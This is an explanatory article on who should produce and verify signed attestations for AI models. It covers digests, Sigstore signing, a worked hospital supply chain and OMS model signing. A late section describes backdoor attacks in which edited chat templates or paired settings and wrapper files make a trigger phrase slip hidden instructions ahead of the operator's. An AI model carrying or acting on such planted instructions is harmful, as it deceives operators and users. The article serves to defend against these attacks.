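# Security attestations in the AI supply chain: who produces them and who verifies them

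## What an attestation is and which parties handle it

An AI product reaches its users through a chain of organisations called the AI supply chain. One collects training data, another trains a model on it, and others adapt the model, store it, host it or build it into software that somebody else buys. A handoff is any point in the chain where an artifact (a file or set of files, such as a model's weights) or a service passes from one organisation to the next. At each handoff, the receiver accepts a good deal without evidence unless the other side supplies a claim that the receiver can check. An attestation is such a claim, made as a signed, machine-readable statement by a named party about a specific artifact. The producer makes and signs the attestation, and the verifier checks it, for itself or on another party's behalf.

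Suppose a bank wants to run Granite, a family of language models whose weights IBM publishes. Its engineers download the weights from a model hub, a service such as Hugging Face that stores and redistributes models. They cannot check the weights by reading them, because weights are only a very large collection of numbers. According to Google, which helped build the signing tools now in use, an attacker along the way could shift the weights slightly, plant behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, or hide code in the saved file. Before loading the files, the bank has to decide whether they are the ones IBM released.

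IBM publishes a small signature file, model.sig, that users can use to verify its files. IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users to confirm that their local copy is complete and unmodified, then run a free program on the folder. They give the program the signature file, the email address under which IBM signs and the login service that verifies that address. The program then accepts or rejects the files. IBM still labels the feature experimental, but it relies on standard parts.

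### Digests, signatures and signing identities

A digest, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone who runs the same algorithm over the same bytes gets the same value, and a change to a single weight produces a different one. Comparing digests will catch a corrupted download, but not an attacker who replaces both the file and the digest published beside it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's model containers compare checksums automatically, while the user checks the signature in a separate step.

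A digital signature guards against the swapped digest. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. A program computes the signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. This check does not identify the holder. Moore (2021) illustrates this in *Santa's signatures part 1* with a holiday card, which anyone can sign as "Santa Claus".

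The receiver therefore needs a link from the key to a name, called the signing identity. In the oldest arrangement, the producer publishes a long-lived public key and guards the matching private key. Sigstore's *Overview*, which describes a free signing service for open-source software, points out that this gives the receiver no independent proof of whose key it is. It adds that a producer whose private key is lost or stolen must convince everyone that the replacement comes from the rightful owner and not from the thief.

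A certificate authority can sign a certificate that binds a public key to its named owner, much as for websites. NVIDIA does this for NGC, its model hub, where users download NVIDIA's certificate and check the model's signature against it. A company can also sign its own certificate, although Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. Both approaches still require someone to protect a private key.

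Sigstore's answer is a short-lived certificate tied to a login or to an automated workflow:

1. The signing program creates a fresh pair of keys in memory.
2. The person logs in through an existing account, or the workflow identifies itself to its platform, and the login service issues a token containing the email address or the workflow's details.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to that identity for a short time.
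4. The program signs the artifact and throws the private key away.

No key is left to steal, and the receiver checks an email address or workflow name instead of a string of digits. IBM signs Granite this way. However, the receiver must now trust Fulcio to bind the right identity to the key, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations* (part of the documentation of the main index of Python packages). Anyone who takes over the login can also sign as its owner.

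The verifier must know beforehand whose name to expect. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises producers to publish that name in a place that only trusted people can edit. It cites the Python Software Foundation, which keeps a table of its signed releases with each release manager's email address and login service. A verifier can easily expect the wrong name. NVIDIA's worked example, for instance, uses a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but it establishes nothing about Meta, which did not sign it.

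A stolen key or hijacked login produces signatures that pass all of these checks. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a thief who uses a phone maker's key to send a malicious update to one targeted customer. The phone accepts the update, and the maker has no way of noticing. A public log of signatures, or transparency log, gives the maker a chance to notice. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records the digest, signature and certificate from each signing, and it is append-only, so existing entries can't be changed or removed. If a verifier requires proof of a log entry, the thief has to leave a public trace. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* applies the same reasoning to an insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it.

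The short-lived certificate has expired by the time anyone checks a model, but the log's timestamp proves that the producer signed while it was valid. Someone still has to monitor the log for misuse. Fulcio's operators leave it to the owners of identities to look for certificates they never requested, and Sigstore's *Security model* concedes that misbehaviour by its own services might go undetected if no outsider monitors the logs.

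### The parts of one attestation

A bare signature over a file carries no account of its own meaning. It might mean "we made this" or "we approve this for production", and the two sides have to agree on which. They also need another set of keys for every further meaning, as SLSA's *Software attestations* points out (SLSA is a specification for securing the way software gets built). An attestation puts the meaning in writing. If a developer's evaluation team wanted to attest a test result for a model, the attestation would have these parts:

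- the subject, meaning the weights file and its digest;
- the claim type, an identifier for "benchmark result" in some agreed format;
- the claim content, such as the name of the test, the score and the date;
- the signer, here the login identity of the evaluation team.

The subject of an attestation identifies artifacts by digest. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the most common format for this part, verifiers match artifacts purely by digest, and the file name is optional. Renaming the weights therefore doesn't affect the match, and a different file with the right name does not match. One subject can also list many files, so a single signature can cover a manifest, the signed list of a model's files with the digest of each. A producer may give several digests for one file, computed by different algorithms, and under the specification a match on any one of them is enough.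 The producer and verifier therefore have to agree on which algorithms to accept, because a verifier that accepts an obsolete one is only as secure as that algorithm.

Attestations commonly use three nested formats. The in-toto statement holds the subject, the claim type (called the predicate type) and the claim content (the predicate). The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) holds the statement and its signature. The Sigstore bundle puts the envelope, the certificate and the log entry in one file, which lets a verifier work offline, as Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* notes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this nesting for models, and the program that checks Granite implements it.

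### Who believes a claim, and what happens if it is false

CoSAI also recommends that receivers handle claims using the claimant model, which comes from the designers of public logs. The producer signs a claim. The receiver decides whether it trusts the signer's identity, then validates the signature, and if both checks pass, it acts on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the receiver trusts that producer less. No central body certifies anyone's honesty, but the signature makes it hard for a producer to disown a false claim.

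The penalty for a false attestation only works if someone discovers that it is false. Google's *The Claimant Model* uses a phone update to show which parties check the claims. The maker claims that the update has a certain digest, that no other update has the same version number, and that it functions correctly with no known routes of attack. The phone's updater relies on these claims when it installs the update. The maker's security team compares digests with the release log and checks that version numbers are unique, while an outside security company analyses the update for malware. Validating a signature is a separate job from testing whether a claim is true, and different organisations often do the two jobs. If nobody can test a claim, the receiver is relying on reputation alone. This is common with AI models. For example, a developer may attest that it trained a model on no customer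 data, and hardly anyone outside the company could show otherwise from the weights.

How much the receiver can test depends on the kind of claim, and CoSAI distinguishes three kinds. In an integrity claim, a named identity asserts that a model has a given digest. IBM's signature on Granite is an integrity claim, and the receiver can test it completely by recomputing the digests.

A provenance claim describes the process and inputs used to make a model. A firm that fine-tunes Granite (trains it further) on insurance correspondence might attest the digests of the original weights and its dataset, and the version of its training program. The receiver can confirm that the original weights are the ones IBM signed. It can rarely repeat the training and get the same weights, so for the rest it relies on the firm or on whatever system recorded the process.

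The remaining category covers any other property, such as a model's score on a named benchmark. CoSAI includes it because the other two categories, which software suppliers already use, are of little help in understanding how a model behaves. A receiver with access to the test can rerun it to check the score, but if the test is private, the receiver has to rely on the signer's word.

### Four things that people call an attestation

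The word "attestation" also has older, broader meanings, and they get confused in procurement. NIST, the US standards agency, lists two of them in its glossary. One is a signature over measurements stored in hardware. The other, from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, is a formal statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. An attestation in this second sense needs neither a file nor a signature.

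| What people call an attestation | Who makes the statement | What it is about | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement about an artifact | The producer, or another party that has examined the artifact | Specific files, identified by digest | Yes for signature, identity and digest; the truth of the content only sometimes |
| Written declaration | A company, in a form, contract or questionnaire | Its own practices | No; a person has to read and judge it |
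| Audit report, such as a SOC 2 report | An outside auditor | A company's controls | No; a person has to read its scope and findings |
| Hardware attestation | A processor, by means of a signing key | The software and data it is running | Yes, against expected values |

The notes to ISO/IEC 17000, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, call a company's statement about itself a declaration and an independent body's statement a certification (the middle two rows of the table). They add that such assurance does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. For hardware, *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes one machine producing evidence about itself and a verifier appraising that evidence so that a third party can decide whether to trust the machine.

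A single product can come with several things called attestations. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reports IBM's claim that its Granite 4.0 models were the first in the world to be both certified under ISO 42001 and cryptographically signed. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so the certificate helps a buyer judge IBM's management but not identify a downloaded file, while the signature does the reverse. A supplier with a clean audit report can truthfully answer "yes" to "do you provide attestations?" without having signed a model. Buyers do better to ask for each thing by its own name and to use "attestation" only for signed statements about artifacts.

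### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature from an expected identity shows that the files have not changed since that identity signed them, but not that the claim is true or the artifact is safe. PyPI's documentation explains that the signature proves only that someone had access to the identity while the package was being built. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious files with cryptographically valid attestations, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

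A signed model can also be bad without anyone breaking into a system, because a developer can unknowingly train it on poisoned data and then sign the weights. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, yet the same paper suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. That is hard to believe, because a signature records who released the file, which would seem to help an injured customer identify whom to sue.

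### The parties in the chain

- A data supplier collects, labels or sells the datasets on which others train.
- A model developer trains a model and releases its weights, or keeps them and sells access.
- A model modifier makes an altered model from an existing one by fine-tuning, merging, conversion to another file format or quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits).
- A model hub stores models and passes them on, sometimes after converting them.
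- A package maintainer publishes the software libraries that load and run the model.
- A cloud host runs the model on its own machines and passes on a service instead of files.
- A software vendor builds the model into a product and sells it.
- A buying organisation puts the product to use, and its acceptance policy sets out in writing whose attestations it trusts and what they must say.

One organisation can hold several of these positions. The bank that downloads Granite is a receiver, and if it fine-tunes the model and shares the result with a subsidiary, it also becomes a producer. The chain also depends on parties that never own or pass on the artifact: the certificate authorities, login services and log operators that support the signatures, the chip makers that support hardware attestation, and the auditors and testing laboratories that make statements about other people's work.

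## Deciding who produces and who verifies each attestation

Any party can sign a statement about any file, so a buyer can collect a folder of valid signatures from people who had no means of knowing whether their statements were true. The industry has no settled division of labour to prevent this. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list a shared convention among the things still missing, one that would fix what each party attests, in how much detail, and who may see it. Two rules settle most cases:

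- The production rule: the party that controlled a step and saw it happen signs the claim about it, as soon as the step is finished.
- The verification rule: the party that bears the loss if a claim is false checks it, as close to use as possible, and delegates the check only to a party it has named.

### A hospital's supply chain

An invented example helps to test them. A laboratory trains a language model and releases its weights openly, and a model hub distributes them. A specialist firm fine-tunes the model on de-identified clinical notes from a data supplier. A volunteer quantizes the fine-tuned model to run on cheaper hardware and publishes the smaller version. A software vendor uses the volunteer's version and open-source packages to build an application that summarizes patient records. A cloud host runs the application, and a hospital buys it.

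The hospital has a contract only with the vendor and never holds the weights, yet a mistake or an attack at any earlier step can affect its patient records. This position is common. Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC (2026) found that organisations deploying AI increasingly rely on components and services outside their direct control, which makes provenance hard to trace.

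### Why the party that did the work should sign

Training is the hardest step for outsiders to check afterwards. An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from the same source code and compare digests, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this fails for training. Processor scheduling and small rounding differences vary from run to run, and these differences compound over millions of updates to the weights. Two honest runs therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. An attacker who controls the training cluster could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger) and still issue valid attestations for the result. Signed records of the process, they argue, only move the receiver's trust from the file to the signer. A signer who did not observe the training can only guess at what happened.

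Controlling a step matters as well as observing it, because a party that can keep intruders out and correct the step when it goes wrong can reasonably be held responsible for a false claim. If the laboratory hires a contractor to run the training, the contractor should sign for the run, and the laboratory should sign for the decision to release the result. The in-toto format suits this arrangement. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), in-toto treats a supply chain as a series of signed records of steps, and a verifier can check that the expected steps produced the files it received.

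A model should be signed early because its files can change between steps. CoSAI's paper on model signing distinguishes a claim made at the end of training from the same claim made at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between, and a signature made only at publication would cover the tampered weights. The paper therefore recommends signing as close as possible to the model's creation, and at the latest when the model goes into a hub. It also describes another attestation at publication as useful evidence of a trusted publishing process.

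Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. Sigstore's developers want to fix this by building signing into machine-learning frameworks, so that the command that saves a model also signs it. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends also signing checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the weights saved during training, and verifying them before the next stage of training uses them, because storage is a common route for insider attacks.

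An engineer who fills in an attestation by hand can misstate what was done, so it helps if the system that did the work produces the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that does this. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform runs the job and generates a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model, along with a signed record of the run. A separate verifier can then check the signatures and compare any file with the record. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, not large language model training.

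Provenance also does not protect against a malicious insider compromising the platform that produces it. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* warns that this is true even at Build Level 3, and tells verifiers to choose carefully which platforms they trust.

### Why the party that bears the loss should check

The party that will bear the loss from a bad model has the strongest reason to check it properly and to refuse it if the check fails. Parties further up the chain would rather see the sale go through. In practice, whoever deploys the system tends to bear the loss. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay the customer $812.02.

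A patient harmed by a wrong summary loses far more than the hospital does, but the patient can't check anything. The rule therefore has to refer to the party that would bear a loss and can also refuse the product. The hospital checks on its patients' behalf because it is the last organisation in the chain that can refuse.

A check can't detect changes made to the files afterwards, so its timing matters. Weights may sit on a shared disk for weeks between download and use. CoSAI's signing paper recommends verifying straight after download and, ideally, again just before the program loads the model into memory. Maruseac and colleagues would add a check each time someone reuses the model, including when another developer builds a new model from it. Checking very large files takes time, and CoSAI accepts that when best to check depends on the overhead and on the threats an organisation faces.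 If the receiver can run only one check, the one just before loading is more useful because it also catches tampering inside the receiver's own storage.

SLSA's *Verifying Artifacts* notes that checking outside a package registry also covers the case where an attacker has compromised the registry itself, and the same holds for a model hub. An early draft of that guidance says that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it".

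Not every receiver can run its own checks. Sigstore lets users check a model themselves or rely on the hub, depending on whom they trust. Relying on another party is dangerous when nobody has agreed to the arrangement. The hospital may assume that the vendor checked the weights, while the vendor assumes that the hub did, and the hub only stores what people upload. CoSAI's 2025 paper on supply-chain risks describes how having so many parties involved makes it hard to say who is responsible for a failure. If the hospital's acceptance policy names the vendor as the party that checks the weights at every deployment, and the contract obliges the vendor to report the result, then a missing report is a warning. The customer still has a duty of its own, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for customers to validate their providers' attestations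 and evaluate the subcontractors behind them.

The verification rule covers the signature, the digest and the match with the acceptance policy. Testing whether the claim is true is a separate job, as with the phone update, and someone else may do it. Suppose the specialist firm in the hospital's chain attests that it licensed its clinical notes from the data supplier. The vendor can confirm that the firm signed the attestation, but if the firm is lying, the supplier is the most likely to notice, provided it can read the claim.

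### A hub that converts, and a reseller that never saw the training

If the hub converts the laboratory's weights into another file format, the converted files have new digests, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches them. The hub, not the laboratory, saw the conversion, so the hub should sign a claim giving the digest of the original, the conversion program and its version, and the digest of the result. The specialist firm then checks the laboratory's signature on the original and the hub's signature on the conversion.

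Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, so the firm can also verify the hub's claim by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. They recommend using digests for all repeatable steps and signed claims about the process only where training makes repetition useless. If a hub converts files without telling its users, they cannot tell a conversion from tampering. They could easily miss the change, because derived files often have the same name as the original.

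A reseller can attest to less than the laboratory can. For example, a company might license the laboratory's model and sell it to hospitals, one of which asks for an attestation about the training data. The reseller can truthfully sign that it received files with a certain digest, checked the laboratory's signature on a certain date and passed the files on unchanged. Any claim about training has to come from the laboratory, so the reseller should forward the laboratory's attestation with the original signature intact. If the reseller repeats the claim under its own name, the buyer can't see that it came from the laboratory, the only party with first-hand knowledge.

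If the laboratory has made no such claim, the reseller should leave the space empty. The reseller can still offer a warranty, a contractual promise to pay if the training data turns out to be unlawful. This written declaration is useful because it moves some of the loss onto the reseller, but it gives the hospital no new information about the data.

### Conflicts of interest in self-made claims

The production rule lets a laboratory attest its own evaluation scores because it ran the tests and saw the results, but the laboratory also wants to sell the model. CoSAI's signing paper argues that producers with better practices will earn more trust and a larger market share, and that prospect also gives a weak producer a reason to overstate. A signature protects the score from later alteration, but the laboratory can still test ten versions of a prompt and report the best one, or train on the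 test questions.

A laboratory's conflict of interest matters more when the receiver cannot test its claims. A laboratory gains nothing by misreporting a digest, since the first check would fail. It could misreport provenance more easily, and scores on private tests most easily of all.

One way to limit the problem is to make the laboratory's own claim easier to audit. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) includes a summary of evaluation and security checks, with their digests, among the claims that should accompany a release. If the attestation also gives the test's version and settings and the digest of the full outputs, a later reviewer can confirm that the outputs they receive are the ones behind the published score.

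The other option is to have somebody else run the test. CoSAI allows any party to add claims about a model's capabilities as separate attestations. An outside evaluator that ran the test controlled that step and saw the result, so under the production rule it signs the attestation for that run. The evaluator has to record the digest of the weights it tested, or the laboratory could submit one model for testing and release another. Evaluators paid by the laboratory also have a conflict of interest, and the attestation should at least disclose the payment.

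Vulnerability scans raise the same conflict in a milder form, because the receiver can usually repeat them. Tan and colleagues want scan results to state the version of the scanning tool. The date matters just as much, since a scan finds only the flaws known on that day. A signed scan from the vendor therefore records what the vendor knew at release. To learn the product's current state, the hospital (or a scanning company it names) needs the bill of materials and a fresh scan. As *Agentic process evidence* notes, a bill of materials lets a user find out which products contain a component that has since proved vulnerable, although it does not record the process that produced them.

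### A developer that keeps its training data secret

A laboratory that won't disclose its training data is still the only party that can make claims about that data. Cesarano and Monperrus write that licences may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and disclosure may expose the developer to legal claims. They conclude that voluntary disclosure will probably not be enough and that regulators or customers will have to insist on disclosure of specific properties.

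The laboratory can commit itself to a list of its data sources without publishing the data. CoSAI's 2025 paper recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version and origin, its checksums, its token counts (a measure of how much text it contains) and the processing applied to it. The laboratory could keep this list private and publish a signed digest of it, so that any later change to the list would be detectable. An auditor could read the list in confidence and sign a narrower claim, for example that no listed source appears on a given blocklist. The weak point is that the auditor would probably never see a dataset that the laboratory used but left off the list.

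Independent checking works better when the secret is a finished file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications. The agency signs a manifest with the digests of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt and software, and records the manifest in a public log when it adopts the policy. When the system starts, a secure processor signs a measurement of what it has loaded, and a verifier that the agency does not run compares this with the manifest. The agency can't change the rubric afterwards without being noticed, and outsiders never see the weights. The arrangement doesn't cover the model's training data. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation of training promising, but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

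In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Investigators could have searched for LAION-5B if each developer had provided a signed list of dataset digests, but when a dataset is secret, only the developer knows that there is anything to search for.

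### What CoSAI assigns to each party

CoSAI's signing paper divides the work between producers, consumers and distributors in a way that fits both rules. A producer must sign every model artifact it makes, including those it derives from earlier ones by fine-tuning, quantization or distillation (training one model to imitate another). A consumer must verify at each phase of use. It checks the signer and the files, and compares any further claims with its own policy. It can also add conditions that no signature covers, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when opened.

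One firm often has to both verify and produce attestations. The specialist firm, for example, has to verify the laboratory's weights before training and then sign its own weights. CoSAI lets such a firm include the information it has validated in its new attestations. It is safer for the firm to attach the laboratory's original claims as well as restating them, for the same reasons that apply to resellers.

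Distributors such as hubs should verify signatures between upload and download, and may reject suspicious models or files that the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI says the hub's check helps protect the hub's own systems but adds "limited value" for consumers, who should still verify the signature themselves.

The paper is less convincing when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, because this is true only for receivers who verify the signature. A hostile hub could also serve an old, validly signed version with a flaw that the laboratory has since fixed, so receivers have to know which version to expect.

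CoSAI's framework of May 2026 covers the whole AI system and starts from the principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Without one, it argues, teams blame each other when an incident spans several suppliers. The framework makes data providers responsible for tracking provenance and model providers responsible for validating and documenting their models. It also lists cryptographic signatures among the core responsibilities in supplying models. The party that serves the model must ensure its integrity when it loads and while it runs. In the hospital's chain, that party is the cloud host, unless the vendor operates the serving software itself.

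The framework is harder to apply than its principle suggests. Its summary of evidence names two accountable parties for three of its five layers, so a buyer still has to break each layer down into activities. Its example of the minimum evidence to require from a model provider includes model cards (descriptions of a model's uses and limits), training data documentation, bias evaluations, results of adversarial testing and a software bill of materials. The list omits a signed manifest, so a hospital that copied it into its contracts would receive nothing that ties the documentation to a particular set of weights. The framework also leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law.

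### The responsibility table

The table below applies both rules to the hospital's chain. A cell that begins with "Gap" marks a job that no party is well placed to do today.

| Handoff | Artifact | Claim needed | Producer | Verifier | If nobody makes or checks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier to specialist firm | De-identified clinical notes | Origin, permission to use them, digest of the dataset | Data supplier | Specialist firm, before training | The firm may train on poisoned notes, or on notes it has no right to use |
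| Laboratory to hub | Original weights | Signed manifest | Laboratory, at the end of training | Hub, at upload | Altered weights circulate under the laboratory's name |
| Laboratory to all later parties | Data behind the original weights | Datasets used, with digests | Laboratory | Gap: only the laboratory can see the data | Nobody can trace a contaminated dataset to this model |
| Laboratory to specialist firm | Evaluation results for the original weights | Score, test version, digest of the weights tested | Outside evaluator, or the laboratory for its own runs | Specialist firm, by rerunning public tests | The firm may choose its starting model on an inflated score |
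| Hub to specialist firm | Original weights, perhaps converted | For a conversion: digests before and after, program used | Hub, for the conversion only | Specialist firm, after download and before loading | The firm cannot tell a conversion from tampering |
| Specialist firm to volunteer | Fine-tuned weights | Signed manifest, digests of the original weights and the notes | Specialist firm | Volunteer, before quantizing | The volunteer may quantize a tampered copy |
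| Volunteer to vendor | Quantized weights | Digests before and after, program and settings | Volunteer | Vendor, by repeating the quantization | The application may contain a deliberately altered model |
| Volunteer to vendor | Evaluation results for the quantized weights | Accuracy on clinical notes | Gap: the specialist firm tested different weights, and the volunteer has no clinical test data | Vendor | Wrong doses or dates may enter patient records |
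| Package maintainers to vendor | Open-source packages | Source code and build process of each package | The platform that built the package | Vendor, at installation | A malicious package runs inside the application |
| Vendor to hospital | Vulnerability scan of the application | Flaws found, date, scanner version, bill of materials | Vendor | Hospital or a scanning company it names, by scanning again | Known flaws stay open |
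| Vendor to cloud host | Application and model files | Signed manifest of the approved files | Vendor | Cloud host, when the model loads | The host may run an old or altered version |
| Cloud host to hospital | Running service | Model and software now in use | Gap: without hardware attestation, the host vouches for itself | Hospital, or an auditor it names | The hospital cannot tell when the model changes |

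The gap for the quantized model is the easiest to overlook because the specialist firm may have published good clinical results for its own weights, but those results apply to a file with a different digest. Cesarano and Monperrus report that quantization can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning, and a summary of a patient's medication involves exact quantities. The vendor should ask for results that name the digest of the file it ships.

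The volunteer is also a weak signer, though the table doesn't mark this as a gap. Under the claimant model, the penalty for a false claim is a loss of trust, and somebody publishing from a new account has little to lose. The vendor can avoid relying on the volunteer by repeating the quantization. Open-source packages pose the same problem on a larger scale, because many maintainers are volunteers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical AI stack of 48 open-source projects pulled in 11,508 packages. No vendor can judge that many signers individually, so vendors have to rely mostly on automated checks and a short list of trusted build platforms.

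Nobody can honestly claim that the model contains no backdoor, so the table omits that claim. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis, which inspects files without running them, cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. A laboratory can attest which tests it ran to look for backdoors, but the hospital should be suspicious of a bare claim that there are none.

When a claim is missing, Tan and colleagues propose quarantining the artifact outside trusted systems and recording what evidence is lacking and how to fix the problem. Their position paper has no measured results, but the approach is sensible because a missing claim does not prove an attack. CoSAI expects supply chains to include both suppliers who sign everything and suppliers who offer only a basic signature, and recommends fallbacks that preserve whatever partial checks are possible.

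Removing the volunteer from the chain would close some gaps. The vendor could get the fine-tuned weights directly from the specialist firm, quantize them itself and pay the firm to rerun its clinical tests on the result. The vendor would then sign for quantization that it controlled, and the test results would apply to the file the hospital uses. The firm would still be testing its own model, so the hospital might prefer to run a trial on its own records before signing the contract.

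## Signing a model at release

Everyone downstream of the laboratory in the hospital's chain depends on a signed manifest of the released files, which only the laboratory can supply. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for these manifests, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size. The free program that IBM's users run on Granite is the reference implementation of OMS.

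### The release procedure

The order below follows CoSAI's signing paper and the documentation of the reference program, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

1. Fix the file set. The developer puts everything that a user needs into one folder: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), the chat template (a small program that lays out a conversation in the form the model expects) and any loading code. Development leftovers come out. By default, the program ignores files belonging to Git, the version-control system.
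2. Compute the digests, one per file, or one per chunk if single files are very large.
3. Build the manifest of file paths and digests in a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest. The developer can also compute a root digest here, a single value for the whole release that other documents can cite.
4. Sign the manifest with a key, a certificate or a login.
5. Publish the signature as a separate file beside the model. CoSAI prefers this detached signature to one written into the weights, because every model format would otherwise need its own extension.
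6. Record the signing in a transparency log, and watch the log for entries that the developer did not make. The program creates the entry itself when the developer signs through Sigstore. A developer who signs with a key or certificate has to arrange a log separately.

The developer should then download the release from the hub and verify it as an outside user would, which also shows whether the hub has converted or dropped any files. Any later change to the folder, even a corrected typo in the description, requires a new manifest and signature. NVIDIA also uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders that an AI agent loads to learn a task. NVIDIA's *signing agent skills* explains that strict verification should fail if someone adds a file after signing.

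### Why one manifest is better than many signatures

If a developer signs each file separately, the receiver of a 30-file model has to fetch and check 30 signatures, and could still miss an attack. CoSAI warns that the parts of a separately signed model can get out of sync. A hostile hub could pair this year's weights with last year's chat template, or leave out a file, and every signature the receiver checked would still be valid. With a single manifest, either change would be detected because the files would no longer match it.

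A hub can still serve a complete older release with its valid signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that receivers also check the model's name and, where available, its version in the signed statement. They can do so only if the developer included that information in the statement.

### What a weights-only signature leaves exposed

Signing only the weights leaves an attacker several ways to change how the model behaves. Editing the chat template is one of the easiest, because the template runs every time somebody sends the model a message. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this attack on eighteen models. They left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to each template, so that a trigger phrase in the user's message placed a hidden instruction ahead of the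 operator's own. The trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and they measured no loss without it. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

Those tests used GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file, so a digest of the file covers the template. But community members, not the model's developer, make many GGUF files, and the developer's signature does not cover those. In other formats, the template can be stored in the tokenizer's files, next to the weights. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the template there, and a signature that covers only the weights would still verify.

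Scripts and settings files need protection as well. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that splits a hidden condition between a settings file and a wrapper script, which prepares the model's input and edits its output. The condition is hard to find by inspecting either file alone. If an attacker adds such a pair to a developer's release, a manifest of the whole folder exposes the change. The manifest does not help if the developer wrote the malicious script or the buyer got the wrapper from somewhere else. Buyers should therefore read the manifest's list of files as well as check that verification succeeded.

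### A worked example: 140 GB in 30 files

Suppose the laboratory releases its model in two formats, safetensors (which stores only data) and pickle, each split into ten 7 GB files. Ten more files, about 20 MB in total, hold the configuration, tokenizer, chat template, licence, model card and similar material. The release totals 30 files and about 140 GB.

Hashing time depends mostly on how fast the disk can read the data. Kliukovkin timed a 140 GB download with and without a separate hashing pass afterwards. The pass added 1,186 seconds, which works out to about 118 MB per second. The table uses that speed and, for comparison, an assumed 1 GB per second.

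| What the program reads | Data | At 118 MB/s | At 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole release | 140 GB | About 20 minutes | 140 seconds |
| Safetensors files and small files | 70 GB | About 10 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Small files only | 20 MB | Under a second | Under a second |

Giving each file its own digest lets a program hash the files in parallel. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, ten cores can hash the ten safetensors files in 7 seconds, provided the disk can supply 10 GB per second. An ordinary digest of the whole release has to be computed in sequence, so it would take 140 seconds on any number of cores. Hashing in chunks also lets several cores share the work on each 7 GB file.

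Signing the manifest takes almost no time because the manifest is only a few kilobytes long, even with the file names. Its thirty SHA-256 digests of 32 bytes each total 960 bytes.

A hospital that loads only the safetensors version needs to hash only half the data. CoSAI cites this as a reason for hashing files individually, but it also says that a signature is valid only if all components match. A receiver that skips the pickle files therefore needs an explicit list of files it may skip. The list should never include the configuration, tokenizer or template, since they take less than a second to check and can change the model's behaviour. The receiver can also avoid a separate hashing pass by hashing the files as they arrive, which added less than 0.1% to Kliukovkin's download time, compared with 53% for hashing afterwards.

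### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a signed envelope and a Sigstore bundle, the three nested formats described earlier. CoSAI considered alternatives, including the SPDX format for bills of materials and the format used for container images, and concluded that they do more than model signing needs. According to OpenSSF, the hashing scheme and signature format stay the same whichever signing method the developer uses. A developer can therefore change methods without redesigning the rest of the release process, although receivers will need to know about the change.

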